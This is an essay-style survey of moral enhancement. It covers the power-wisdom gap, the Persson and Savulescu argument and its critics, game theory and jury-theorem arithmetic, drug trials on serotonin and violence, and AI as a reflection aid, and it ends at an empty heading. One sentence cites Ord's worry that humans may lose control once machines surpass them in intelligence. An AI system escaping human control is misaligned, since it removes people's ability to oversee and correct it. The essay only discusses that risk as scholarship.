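# Can AI-Assisted Moral Reflection Narrow the Gap Between Human Power and Human Wisdom?

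## Power, wisdom and the idea of moral enhancement

Moral enhancement is the deliberate improvement of people's moral judgement, motivation or conduct, especially by technology. Its first academic defenders, writing in 2008, considered biomedical means, such as treatments to reduce racial aversion or violent aggression. Later proposals involve artificial intelligence (AI) programs that give moral advice, ask the user questions, run group deliberations or estimate what someone would want after long thought. Many of these proposals rest on the claim that technology has increased human power much faster than humans have grown in wisdom.

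The atomic bomb is the standard case of a capability that arrived before any settled view on its use. In June 1945, five weeks before the first test, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project sent their government a secret memorandum, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They described themselves as a small group who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They had started work because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany had surrendered the month before. They argued against dropping the weapon on Japan without warning, because the United States would lose the trust it needed for an international ban. They proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island instead, and asked that the country's highest political leaders consider the matter, not military tacticians alone.

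Two bombs fell on Japan that August. Historians still dispute whether the scientists' plan would have worked, but the device was clearly nearly finished when a handful of people began to argue, in secret, about what it was for. Even they underestimated how fast the weapon would develop. Franck and colleagues thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be possible in ten years, but the July test reached roughly that figure.

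### Power and the three parts of wisdom

In this debate, "power" is a neutral term for the range and scale of the effects people can bring about, including how many kinds of thing they can do, how many others they can affect, over what distance and for how long. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) credits the growth of power with reducing extreme poverty from 19 people in 20 before the Industrial Revolution to about one in ten, and with more than doubling life expectancy. The same growth also produced single bombs with more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War.

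Wisdom is harder to define. In his 1950s essay *Knowledge and Wisdom*, Bertrand Russell listed its ingredients: a sense of proportion, an awareness of the ends of life, freedom from personal prejudice, and feelings wide enough to give distant people and times their due weight. His list combines knowledge with caring but includes little about groups. When discussing enhancement, it helps to separate three capacities, because a person or a society can have one without the others. They are moral judgement (judging well what matters), moral motivation (acting on that judgement) and collective choice (deciding well as a group).

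Take judgement first. Russell imagined a medical researcher whose work absorbs all his energy, who succeeds in cutting infant deaths across Asia and Africa, and who never asks whether the food supply will keep up. The motive is excellent and so is the science. What the researcher lacks is a view of the whole. (Russell expected living standards to fall as a result. World poverty has since shrunk, so the example works better as a picture of an unasked question than as a forecast.)

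People can know what they should do and still lack the motivation to do it. By 1949, agricultural science had established how to stop soil exhaustion, but Russell, in *The Impact of Science on Society*, doubted that anyone would do what was necessary, because the demand for food was so insistent and the immediate profit so great.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is one of the best examples of how collective choice can go wrong. Kennedy and Khrushchev both judged correctly that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and by Ord's account both went to great lengths to avoid one. A Soviet general nevertheless shot down an American spy plane against Khrushchev's orders. Kennedy had agreed beforehand to respond to such a loss with an immediate strike on Cuba, but he changed his mind. The Americans did not know that the Soviet forces on the island had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons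 for destroying an invasion fleet. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have ended in nuclear war at between 10 and 50 percent.

Groups can also fail without any accident or misunderstanding. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2016) blames many of humanity's stubborn problems on bad Nash equilibria, a diagnosis he takes from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Suppose two fleets share a fishing ground. If both hold back, each earns 3. If only one overfishes, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. If both overfish, each earns 1. A fleet earns more by overfishing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both overfish and each earns 1 instead of 3.

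The three capacities interact. If captains cared enough about each other's livelihoods, or about the fish, their payoffs would change, and they might limit their catch without a treaty. But a captain who holds back alone loses income and saves few fish, so a tool that only sharpened that captain's moral judgement would leave the fishery in about the same state.

### How the idea of a gap developed

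The worry that human power is outgrowing human wisdom predates the atomic bomb. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, a reply to a hopeful book by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, Russell (1924) feared that science would serve the power of dominant groups rather than human happiness. His concern there was mostly about who would hold the new powers. In a November 1949 lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine, which became a chapter of *The Impact of Science on Society*, he described a more general problem, a "race between human skill as to means and human folly as to ends". He argued that if people pursue foolish ends, every gain in their skill makes matters worse. In his view, humanity had survived so far because ignorance and incompetence limited the harm its folly could do, and science was removing that protection.

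In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) argued that older moral codes offer little help with modern technology. They dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because human actions had little effect beyond them; a fisherman in antiquity could not empty the sea. Kant could therefore hold that ordinary people know well enough what to do without any knowledge of science. Modern technology, by contrast, affects the whole biosphere. Its effects accumulate and are irreversible, and each change alters the conditions for the next, so past experience becomes a less useful guide. Kant's test of whether one could will one's own rule as a universal law also fails to rule out actions that endanger humanity's survival, since Jonas saw no logical contradiction in humanity coming to an end.

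The remaining problem is what Jonas called "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee", and also over our power to evaluate and judge. People do not know what their actions will lead to, and even if they did, they would not be sure how to value the results. Jonas thought ignorance of the consequences was itself a reason for restraint, which he called the second best to wisdom. He admitted that he had no such remedy for uncertainty about values, because he thought modern science had eroded the idea of an objective norm. He also made a point that has lasted well, that representative government hardly takes account of the interests of future generations because they have no vote and no lobby.

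In 1994 the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that humans have become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise", a phrase most later writers repeat. Ord quotes it and estimates the risk of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the twenty-first. He expects the risk to keep rising as long as power grows faster than wisdom. Even if it stayed at one in six, the chance of surviving four centuries would be (5/6)⁴, or about 48 percent, and the chance of surviving ten would be about 16 percent. This explains why he calls the situation unsustainable and not merely dangerous. His risk estimates are one philosopher's best guesses, since unprecedented events have no past frequency to measure.

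Tegmark argued that the lag between power and wisdom matters more now than it did before. People used to acquire wisdom by making mistakes, inventing fire extinguishers after they had fire and seat belts after they had cars. This worked because they learned in time. With nuclear weapons, engineered organisms or very capable AI, the first mistake may leave no chance to learn from it, so people have to learn beforehand. His "wisdom race" is a broad notion, though, and includes laws, economic incentives and technical research on keeping AI beneficial, much of which has little to do with anyone's moral character.

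By 2026, people who build AI were writing about this theme too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity would soon receive almost unimaginable power, and that it was deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems were mature enough to wield it. Kahn (2026) described in *Fortune* the stir that the 20,000-word essay caused.

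The tradition is long, but its writers agree less about the cause of the problem than their shared imagery suggests. Russell thought the obstacle was "evil passions" such as fear, hatred and lust for power. If he was right, changing people is the natural remedy. If the problem is incentives, as Tegmark thinks, kinder people in the same situation may do only a little better, and effort should go into institutions. If the problem is poor foresight, people need better prediction, or more caution where prediction fails.

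Power and wisdom also have no common unit, so the gap between them cannot be measured. And wisdom has grown too. Ord himself describes a gradual widening of moral concern to women, children, the poor, foreigners and minorities, a turn away from violence, and, in the last sixty years, a new regard for animals and the environment. Reformers and activists won those changes, which did not follow automatically from wealth. These points weaken the claim that power has outrun wisdom, but they leave a more modest and still serious one, that some present powers demand more judgement, restraint and cooperation than people now reliably show.

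### Moral enhancement, education and reflection

If the shortfall is partly in people, one response is to improve them. Parents, schools and religions have always tried to do this through moral education, which uses reasons, examples and practice. The learner can usually see what the teacher is doing and object. Moral enhancement has the same aim but a wider choice of methods, some of which require no understanding from the person being changed. For example, a drug could reduce a patient's aggression whether or not the patient had any view about aggression.

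Cognitive enhancement, by contrast, improves memory, attention or reasoning for whatever purpose the user has. A pill that kept a surgeon alert would also keep a poisoner alert. Russell's argument about means and ends applies here, because people who become cleverer without changing their aims have simply gained more power. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, the most prominent advocates of moral enhancement by biological means, start from a similar worry.

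Jonas raised the main doubt about such means in 1973. He asked whether schools should give children drugs to make them willing to learn, and whether doctors should pacify aggression with electrodes in the brain. He thought each such shortcut around the human way of dealing with human problems takes something from personal dignity, even with consent and no side effects. He also asked who would choose the model of a better human being for genetic design, by what standards and with what knowledge. The question of who sets the standard applies fully to AI. The objection to shortcuts applies less to a program that argues with its user, as a teacher would, than to one that steers the user unnoticed.

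A program that helps people reflect needs some idea of what good reflection is. The account philosophers most often use is reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person using it adjusts their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Suppose Anna believes that one must always keep a promise. On her way to a lunch she has promised to attend, she finds a stranger injured in a road accident who needs her help. She is sure she should stop, so she amends her principle to allow breaking a promise when doing so would prevent serious harm.

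Then she meets another case. She has promised her brother money for a holiday, and learns that the same sum, given to a good medical charity, would probably save a child's life abroad. Under her amended principle she should break the promise, yet she feels that she should keep it. She can narrow the principle again, perhaps to emergencies directly in front of her, but then she needs a reason why distance should matter. Or she can keep the principle and conclude that her feeling about the holiday was wrong. Neither the principle nor the feeling automatically takes priority. She has reached equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree and she can explain why, at least until a new case or argument creates another conflict.

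The method partly avoids the obstacle that stopped Jonas, since it begins from the convictions people already have and needs no proven foundation for ethics. That starting point is also its weakness, because someone with prejudiced convictions may make them perfectly consistent and remain prejudiced. Defenders therefore insist on bringing in facts, rival theories and other people's views. The method also concerns only judgement, so Anna may decide that the charity should have the money and still pay for the holiday. Two people who reflect equally carefully may settle on different principles.

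### AI as a new power and as an aid to judgement

A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce language and hold a conversation. More than a billion people now use chatbots that run on these models, so any effect the chatbots have on moral thinking, good or bad, could be widespread.

AI is first of all a source of power. Ord points out that humans control the rest of the world because of their mental abilities, and sees no obvious reason why they would stay in charge once machines surpass them in general intelligence. Amodei's warning is also about AI. But a system that can converse about any subject can also help people with judgement. It can raise the question about food that the medical researcher never asked, or ask Anna about the holiday case after she has settled the one about the accident. Some philosophers want an AI adviser that approximates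 an ideal observer, an imaginary judge with all the relevant facts and no bias. Others hope that AI could support a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out its values before taking steps it cannot reverse.

One of Russell's examples comes close to describing such a tool. Mr A and Mr B hate each other, and each keeps an appalling list of the other's vices, partly true and partly false. A go-between tells each what the other says. At first this only makes the hatred worse, but with enough patience and persuasiveness the go-between may convince both that the other has no more than the normal share of human wickedness, and that the feud is harming them both. A chatbot could play that part for millions of people at once, but it could equally well help someone like Mr A add to his list.

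## The argument that human morality lags behind human power

The best-known argument for technical moral enhancement comes from the philosophers Persson and Savulescu, then at Gothenburg and Oxford. They published a first version in 2008, mainly as a warning about drugs and genetic changes that would make people cleverer, and a broader one in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. The broader version has four premises and a conclusion:

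1. It is easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent.
2. Technology multiplies the power to harm and puts it in more hands.
3. Human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups with simple tools, and it copes badly with powers that reach across the world and into the far future.
4. Moral education and liberal democracy will not correct this in time.
5. Therefore people should look for technical means of moral enhancement, and use them if they work.

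Persson and Savulescu call the outcome they fear most Ultimate Harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they give the example of a superpower that exterminates all sentient life with its nuclear weapons. They assume that present arsenals could do this, which is a much stronger claim than that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. Nobody could guarantee the opposite, that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

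### Harming and benefiting

The first premise rests on an everyday case. Most readers of a philosophy journal have access to a car and live near many other people. On any day they could kill several pedestrians by driving into a crowd, but very few will ever have the chance to save that many lives at once.

The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, thought the premise that it is easier to do harm than good was plainly false. The 2008 version of the argument had cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in a couple of minutes, and commented that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives so fast. Harris answered with someone who notices a fire in a school and raises the alarm, and with Jasper Schuringa, the passenger who in December 2009 jumped on a man trying to blow up an airliner as it came in to land at Detroit. The plane carried 290 people,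 nine times the number who died at Virginia Tech. Harris's other main example was the vaccination that ended smallpox, a disease that killed between 300 and 500 million people in the twentieth century. Because the protection is permanent, the number of lives saved keeps growing.

Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never denied such rescues, but that chances to make them are rarer than chances to do harm. Schuringa could save 290 people only because someone else had just put them in danger, whereas a driver can do harm on any day. They concede that a well-off person can save many lives (1,350 over a lifetime, by their estimate) by giving to effective charities. But they attribute this to special circumstances, namely charities that other people have already built and enormous inequality between countries.

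They compare the effort needed to eradicate smallpox with the effort needed to spread it. The World Health Organization's campaign took ten years, from 1967 to 1977, and had to cover every country, including the worst run. A group that deliberately released the virus could start a global epidemic much faster. Colonists spread the disease with infected blankets without any medical knowledge, while protection required a vaccine. Even if smallpox were as easy to stop as to spread, an attacker could switch to another method, so defenders would have to guard against all of them.

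Their second argument is weaker. A human life depends on countless conditions, and whoever removes one of them takes away all the good that the life still had in store. A rescuer secures only one of these conditions, so in their view the rescuer cannot claim credit for everything that follows, and killing harms more than saving benefits. But in the same article they define a benefit as making someone better off than they would have been without the act. By that definition, a man who gives a drowning woman forty more years by pulling her from a river benefits her exactly as much as a murderer would have harmed her by taking those years away.

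The argument about opportunity is still enough for their purposes. Harris objected that a person who kills the owner of a doomsday machine saves the world as quickly as the owner could have destroyed it. That is true, but the world is safe only until another such owner comes along, and Harris also wrote that safety can never be ensured.

Persson and Savulescu note that pilots, doctors and chefs are responsible for hundreds of lives but very rarely kill anyone on purpose, which they attribute to laws and security measures. If they are right, institutions can offset much of the ease of harming without any change in people's characters.

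### More power in more hands

In the mid-twentieth century, only a few governments could have caused destruction on a planetary scale. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century many more people, "perhaps millions", will be able to do so using biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. Even if only a tiny fraction of humanity wants to use such weapons, they argue, a huge population is bound to contain some who do.

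The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how many people are able to cause one. Suppose N people can, and each has the same independent probability p of doing so in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − p, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, and the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| People with the means | Yearly probability for each | Yearly risk of a catastrophe |
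|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000, after everyone's probability halves | 1 in 200,000 | about 99% |
| 1,000,000, of whom 900,000 become wholly safe | 1 in 100,000 for the other 100,000 | about 63% |

These numbers are invented, since nobody knows N or p, but the pattern holds for any large N. Halving everyone's willingness to do harm would be a huge moral achievement, but it would barely change the result. To bring the yearly risk from a million people back to 1 percent, each person's probability would have to fall a thousandfold, to 1 in 100 million.

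The danger is unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose that 100 people among the million each have a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and that everyone else has none. The expected number of catastrophes is still ten. Treating all the other 999,900 people would not directly reduce the risk, and treating 90 of the dangerous hundred would still leave a risk of about 65 percent. Raising average morality therefore does little if it misses the worst actors, who are probably the least likely to volunteer for a drug or ask a chatbot what is wrong with their values. It might still help indirectly if more moral colleagues and neighbours noticed and reported a plot.

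Harris made a similar point without the arithmetic. He objected that a single malevolent person is enough to create the risk Persson and Savulescu wanted to eliminate, while their treatment would at best reduce malevolence. They answered that they had called moral enhancement necessary for removing the danger, not sufficient. Even "necessary" looks doubtful, because the risk in the formula also depends on how many people have access to dangerous materials. If tighter controls by governments and laboratories cut that number from a million to 1,000, the risk would fall to about 1 percent with no change in anyone's morals.

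Some of the danger also comes from people who mean no harm. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots, and that one could be too many. A kind and conscientious technician can still misjudge a risk. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence and negligence may be just as much of a problem as malice.

Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper concluded that scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse" until effective moral enhancement exists, and that making people cleverer would aggravate the problem. Harris took them to be recommending delay, and objected that people would die every day as a result, since faster science would bring new treatments, antidotes to engineered diseases and perhaps ways to divert asteroids. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, pointed out that the scientific progress they fear could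 also make dramatic moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argued that the proposal threatens the development of the moral enhancement it calls for. Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never proposed a halt, and that research on moral enhancement depends on continued scientific progress. This answer is sensible, but it means that the power to harm will keep growing while people look for the remedy.

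### A moral psychology for small groups

In *Unfit for the future*, a magazine article drawn from their book, Savulescu and Persson (2012) say they think human morality took shape when people lived in groups of at most about 150, knew one another, and had tools that affected a few acres. Several tendencies that worked well in that setting now cause trouble.

Because of nearness bias, people care more about the next few months than about the distant future, and more about family and friends than about strangers. Empathy responds to individuals but hardly at all to quantities. According to *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017), one person suffering in front of us can arouse as much sympathy as a crowd, and people known only through a statistic arouse very little. People also feel responsible for what they cause, so they feel less guilty about harm they merely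 allow, and even less guilty when thousands of others contribute to the same harm and nobody can single out their own part in it.

Climate change involves all of these at once. Billions of people each add an undetectable amount of carbon dioxide to the air, so nobody can point to a victim of their own driving. The heaviest burden falls on poor countries and on people not yet born. Savulescu and Persson compare the situation to a pasture that herdsmen share, which poses the same problem as the two fleets' fishing ground. In a village the herdsmen can watch and shame one another. Among billions of strangers, cheating is harder to detect, and trust is weaker to begin with. (They also expected in 2012 that the damage would probably not begin to bite until the end of this century, which now looks much too late.)

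A moderate moral improvement in most people would help limit climate change even if the most selfish people did not improve, because the harm comes from everyone's combined emissions and one person's hardly matter. In bioterrorism, a few people can do great harm, so the two threats that Persson and Savulescu discuss most call for different remedies. A tool that nudged the average person towards more concern for the future could help with the climate but do almost nothing to prevent bioterrorism.

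The philosophers Buchanan and Powell accept much of the evolutionary story, but their book *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) is the most thorough challenge to this picture. They argue that evolved traits need not be rigid. Some species of water flea, for example, grow protective armour only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders similarly develops when people grow up among signs of danger, such as infectious disease, scarcity or a culture that depicts other groups as threats, and that people can develop a more inclusive morality in safer conditions. They argue that we need to know how a trait works now to tell whether it can change, and that once we know this, its origins add nothing.

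Persson and Savulescu answered that this model covers only a fragment of moral psychology. People neglect future generations, who pose no threat to anyone, so a response to threats cannot explain that neglect. Favouritism towards relatives thrives in palaces, where only power and status are scarce. No amount of social reform is likely to make parents impartial between their own children and other people's.

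They are right that the water flea does not explain everything on their list, but institutions may still be able to limit the harm from the rest. Many people who would never save for old age have a pension anyway, because an employer or the state deducts the contributions before they can spend them. This does not weaken their bias towards the near future, but it reduces the damage the bias does.

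Persson and Savulescu have also softened their position. In 2017 they called the way concern fades with distance "hard-wired" and largely insensitive to rational persuasion. In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019), they maintained that altruism is less stubbornly parochial than Buchanan and Powell suppose. They argued that people can choose to imagine what a stranger is feeling, and that good reasoning about which differences between people matter can extend their sympathy.

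That later view leaves more room for tools that help people reflect. If Buchanan and Powell are right, such a tool could help where someone's hostility rests on false beliefs about outsiders, but it could not remove a real epidemic or food shortage. For a bias like the neglect of large numbers, a program could show users that they would pay as much to save one child as to save a hundred, but their feelings might not change. Persson and Savulescu compare such attitudes to a phobia of spiders, which persists in people who know that the local spiders are harmless.

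### Education, democracy and the jury theorem

The case against relying on moral education is that Buddha, Confucius and Socrates taught some 2,500 years ago, and people still lack the basic ethical skills to keep their own survival out of danger. Persson and Savulescu accept that there has been moral progress, but say it is nowhere near the technological progress of the same period. As evidence, they point out that readers can still learn about morality from Buddha and from Plato's Socrates, while the physics and chemistry of that time are hopelessly out of date. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some moral insights may have been easier to reach early than the laws of physics were, and the societies in which these teachers lived also accepted slavery.

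Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose voters choose between two policies, one of which is right, and each voter independently has the same probability of choosing it. If that probability is even slightly above one half, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With 10,001 voters and a probability of 0.51, the expected number of correct votes is about 5,101. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that number, is √(10,001 × 0.51 × 0.49), or about 50. A majority takes 5,001 votes, two standard deviations below the expected number, so the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figure is only about 74 percent.

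Savulescu and Persson argue that if nearness bias makes each voter slightly more likely to be wrong than right about climate policy, then by the same theorem a large electorate is nearly certain to fail. If each voter has a 0.49 probability of being right, the expected number of correct votes drops to about 4,900. A majority is two standard deviations above that, so the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time.

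The mathematics is correct, but it may not describe real elections. The two philosophers infer from general biases that voters do worse than chance on climate policy, but give no figures for how often voters choose well. The theorem also assumes independent votes. People who read the same newspapers, belong to the same party or share the same bias tend to be wrong together, so 10,001 of them contribute far less information than 10,001 independent voters would. Both the 98 percent and the 2 percent then become less extreme. Savulescu and Persson also acknowledge that the right policy may not be on the ballot.

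In this example, raising the average voter's accuracy by two percentage points takes the group from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. A reflection tool that slightly improved ordinary judgement could therefore be very valuable, provided it did not lead all its users into the same mistake.

AI-assisted reflection may help in climate politics. Buchanan and Powell argue that much of the opposition to climate action in the United States comes from false beliefs, such as that the science is ambiguous or a hoax, and not from indifference to other people. They don't find it credible that a drug or a genetic change could alter these interconnected beliefs or the habits of trust that sustain them. A patient conversation about evidence and expertise might do better, although people who distrust climate scientists may distrust a chatbot too.

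### Moral progress and what it shows

Buchanan and Powell also think that the pessimists underrate what culture has already achieved. They cite the abolition of slavery, the spread of human rights and the near absence of war between developed democracies, none of which involved biomedical treatment. They note that successful reforms tend to go unnoticed because later generations take them for granted.

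Persson and Savulescu reply that these are mostly changes in official morality. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires member states to pay full regard to the welfare of animals as sentient beings, yet farmers in the EU breed and kill billions of animals for food. Decades ago the United Nations asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income to reduce global inequality, but only a few do. Outwardly civilised societies committed genocide in the twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu argue that people's motivation and conduct lag well behind the declarations and are what needs to improve.

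The two sides agree more here than they seem to. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" that becomes widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions and can wear away if harsh conditions return. Persson and Savulescu have a similar fear, and add that climate change could bring harsh conditions back. But Persson and Savulescu are too quick to discount laws and declarations. A law against slavery protects people even when their neighbours' attitudes have not changed. Motives become decisive when a law needs votes to pass, or when the authorities stop enforcing it.

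In *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?*, Fabiano (2020) also questions the historical record of moral progress. Abolition in the United States took a civil war. The decline of war may owe something to nuclear deterrence or to the greater average distance between states, and some statistical work suggests that wars have become rarer but deadlier. If so, a few peaceful decades are weak evidence of progress. The attempt to bring democracy to Iraq cost over a trillion dollars and led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. Fabiano suggests that a technology that helped slaveholders see enslaved people as their equals might have prevented the American Civil War.

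These are good reasons not to assume that moral progress is automatic or easy. But the comparison with moral enhancement is lopsided because it weighs the known harms of real reforms against the unknown harms of a treatment that does not exist. For the treatment to have helped end slavery, slaveholders would also have had to agree to take it.

This history is moderately encouraging for reflection tools. Reformers relied on argument and public pressure, and a program that helps people examine their views would extend the role of argument. But the gap between declarations and conduct is a warning that users, like Anna, might settle on a principle and not act on it.

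### When the problem is coordination

Another explanation is that people's morals are adequate and their situation is at fault. In *Climate Change, Cooperation, and Moral Bioenhancement*, Handfield, Huang and Simpson (2016) use two game theory models to work out when better dispositions would help.

The two overfishing fleets were in a prisoner's dilemma. In Handfield and colleagues' version, each of two people can give up 1 unit so that the other gains 4. If one of them values the other's gain at some fraction w of their own, helping makes sense to that person whenever 4w is greater than 1, so caring more than a quarter as much about a stranger as about oneself is enough. The case for moral enhancement looks strong when both people care this much, but it weakens when one of them cares about nobody, because that person can gain the 4 and give up nothing.

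Handfield and colleagues expect people who exploit trust to become more common as trusting people do, because trust makes exploitation more profitable. They cite survey evidence that the most trusting people earn about 14 percent less than people with a median level of trust and are more likely to say they have been cheated. This is only a correlation, and being poor or living among cheats could also affect how people answer. They acknowledge that no experiment has yet tested their prediction about enhanced individuals.

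The stag hunt gives a different result. Two hunters who cooperate catch a stag, worth 4 to each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Waiting for the stag is the better choice only if the chance that the other will turn up is above three quarters, since 4 × ¾ = 3. A hunter who puts the chance at 60 percent will go for the hare, but the same hunter will wait for the stag at 80 percent. The hunters can therefore cooperate without becoming better people if each has good reason to believe the other will turn up.

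International emissions cuts may resemble a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma, if every country gains once enough of them take part. More trust would help in a stag hunt, but people often cannot tell which game they are in, and a general increase in trust would leave them open to exploitation whenever it turned out to be a prisoner's dilemma. Handfield and colleagues point to eBay, where strangers trade because they can see each other's records, and argue that the main obstacles to cooperation are social and institutional.

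Persson and Savulescu reasonably answer that somebody has to create the institutions. Agreements that would solve the climate problem have been under discussion for decades, and in a democracy voters must first elect politicians who will propose such measures. Buchanan and Powell think institutions also shape attitudes, and that those rewarding cooperation gradually make people less selfish. Both can be true, in which case it makes sense to direct effort wherever it has the most effect.

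If coordination is the main difficulty, a useful program would help the parties find out what each would accept, or give each one credible evidence that the others intend to do their share.

### How strong a conclusion?

Persson and Savulescu have softened their conclusion. In 2008 they argued that any safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. By 2017 they described their proposal as "cautious". They no longer ranked biomedical means above education or institutions, and they doubted that safe and effective ones would appear in the foreseeable future. They asked only that researchers look into such means, given how much is at stake. Buchanan and Powell find this modest version hard to fault but not very interesting, because it does not settle how much effort biomedical research deserves compared with everything else.

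They also accuse Persson and Savulescu of inconsistency, because if culture is too weak to solve humanity's problems, it also seems too weak to produce the political will to treat whole populations. Persson and Savulescu answer that people can act well in advance even when they would fail in the moment. Someone who calmly recognizes that they ought to fly less, and knows they will give in when a convenient flight comes up, might agree to a treatment beforehand. This is plausible, but it supports the rival view equally. A voter with enough resolve beforehand to accept a moral drug might also have enough to support a tax on flights, which is already an option and works on people who refuse the drug.

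Two other objections concern moral enhancement itself more than the need for it. Andersson, in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, asks how morally deficient people could run such a programme well. Harris fears that it would threaten the freedom to do wrong. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) extend this dispute to an imaginary "God Machine" that blocks atrocious decisions.

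If the four premises are sound, they support any technique that improves moral conduct quickly enough, including software, because none of them is specific to drugs or genes. Persson and Savulescu turn to biology because they think that people often know what is right but lack the motivation to do it, and that more knowledge or intelligence would not fix this. A treatment that acted directly on motivation might, but in 2019 they still thought there had been too little research to tell.

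## Moral enhancement by drugs and brain stimulation

The case for biological treatment starts with people who know what they ought to do but fail to do it. In Persson and Savulescu's account, such people feel some sympathy, for example for the global poor, but give in to temptation. People at the psychopathic end of the spectrum may understand that they ought to help but feel no sympathy. More sympathy would help in both cases, provided it came in response to reasons. A drug that made its user feel warmth regardless of the circumstances would not count, because sympathy is always for someone's suffering. Persson and Savulescu think the capacity for sympathy is partly biological because women generally have more of it than men, though upbringing might also explain the difference. They suggest making men more like women in this respect.

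Moral enhancement is hard to achieve because a treatment must make people respond more strongly to the interests of others without clouding their judgement, and the change must show in their behaviour. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (Kudlek, 2022) lists drugs, deep brain stimulation, and genetic selection or engineering as possible techniques. Most of the human evidence concerns drugs that doctors already prescribe for other purposes.

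### Serotonin and harm

Citalopram is a common antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 89 healthy volunteers either citalopram or a placebo. Each volunteer then made 172 choices that traded money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. At the end, the computer carried out one of the choices.

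The researchers summed up each person's aversion to harm in a number between 0 and 1, κ (kappa). Leaving out a correction for loss aversion, the value of accepting a deal is

(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks.

Someone with a κ of 0 accepts any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ close to 1 gives up large sums to prevent a single shock. Each volunteer had one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. Volunteers on placebo valued preventing one shock at 44p for the stranger and 35p for themselves. Those on citalopram valued it at 73p and 60p. Over the whole experiment, they chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger than volunteers on placebo did.

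That is a large effect for one dose, but it was not specifically moral. The volunteers also spared themselves about 30 shocks, so the drug seems to have made pain matter more, whoever felt it. In a companion experiment with 86 volunteers, levodopa, a Parkinson's drug that raises dopamine, reduced the extra weight people gave to the stranger's pain, and they chose about ten more shocks for the stranger. An earlier citalopram experiment, with 24 volunteers according to NEJM Clinician, included a game in which a player can punish an unfair offer by refusing it. People on the drug refused fewer unfair offers, so they did less harm but also let more unfair players go unpunished.

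The best evidence on behaviour outside the laboratory comes from an Australian trial of sertraline, another antidepressant that acts on serotonin. In *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*, Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 630 impulsive men with at least two convictions for violence to a year of sertraline or placebo. During that year, 22.6 percent of the sertraline group and 22.5 percent of the placebo group committed a violent offence that led to a conviction. The drug may still work, since only about a quarter of the men were still taking their tablets at the end of the year, and the result is compatible with anything from a 25 percent lower risk to a 34 percent higher one.

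The results for domestic violence looked more hopeful. Over two years, 28.2 percent of the sertraline group and 35.7 percent of the placebo group committed a domestic violence offence, a difference that just reaches statistical significance. But the researchers had planned to compare the groups at twelve months, when the difference (19.1 against 24.8 percent) was not significant, and added the two-year analysis afterwards. In The Independent's *Antidepressant shows surprising impact in reducing domestic violence, major trial finds*, several of them nevertheless described both the twelve-month and two-year differences as significant reductions. They also credited the drug with a 35 percent fall in anger during the first four weeks, when every man was taking it, so there was no placebo group for comparison. At week 22, fewer than half the men completed the questionnaire on anger, irritability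 and assault. Among those who did, scores had dropped by about 25 points in both groups, although the placebo group had been off the drug for months.

Regular contact with staff may have helped these men more than sertraline did. Everyone in the trial had weekly phone calls, a crisis line, and access to nurses, psychologists and psychiatrists. *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* (Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared the placebo group with men who began the four-week run-in but went no further. After adjusting for criminal and psychiatric history, it estimated that the men on placebo committed an average of 0.37 fewer domestic-violence offences each over a year. However, the men were not randomly assigned to stay or leave, so those who stayed may simply have been steadier.

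### Oxytocin and trust

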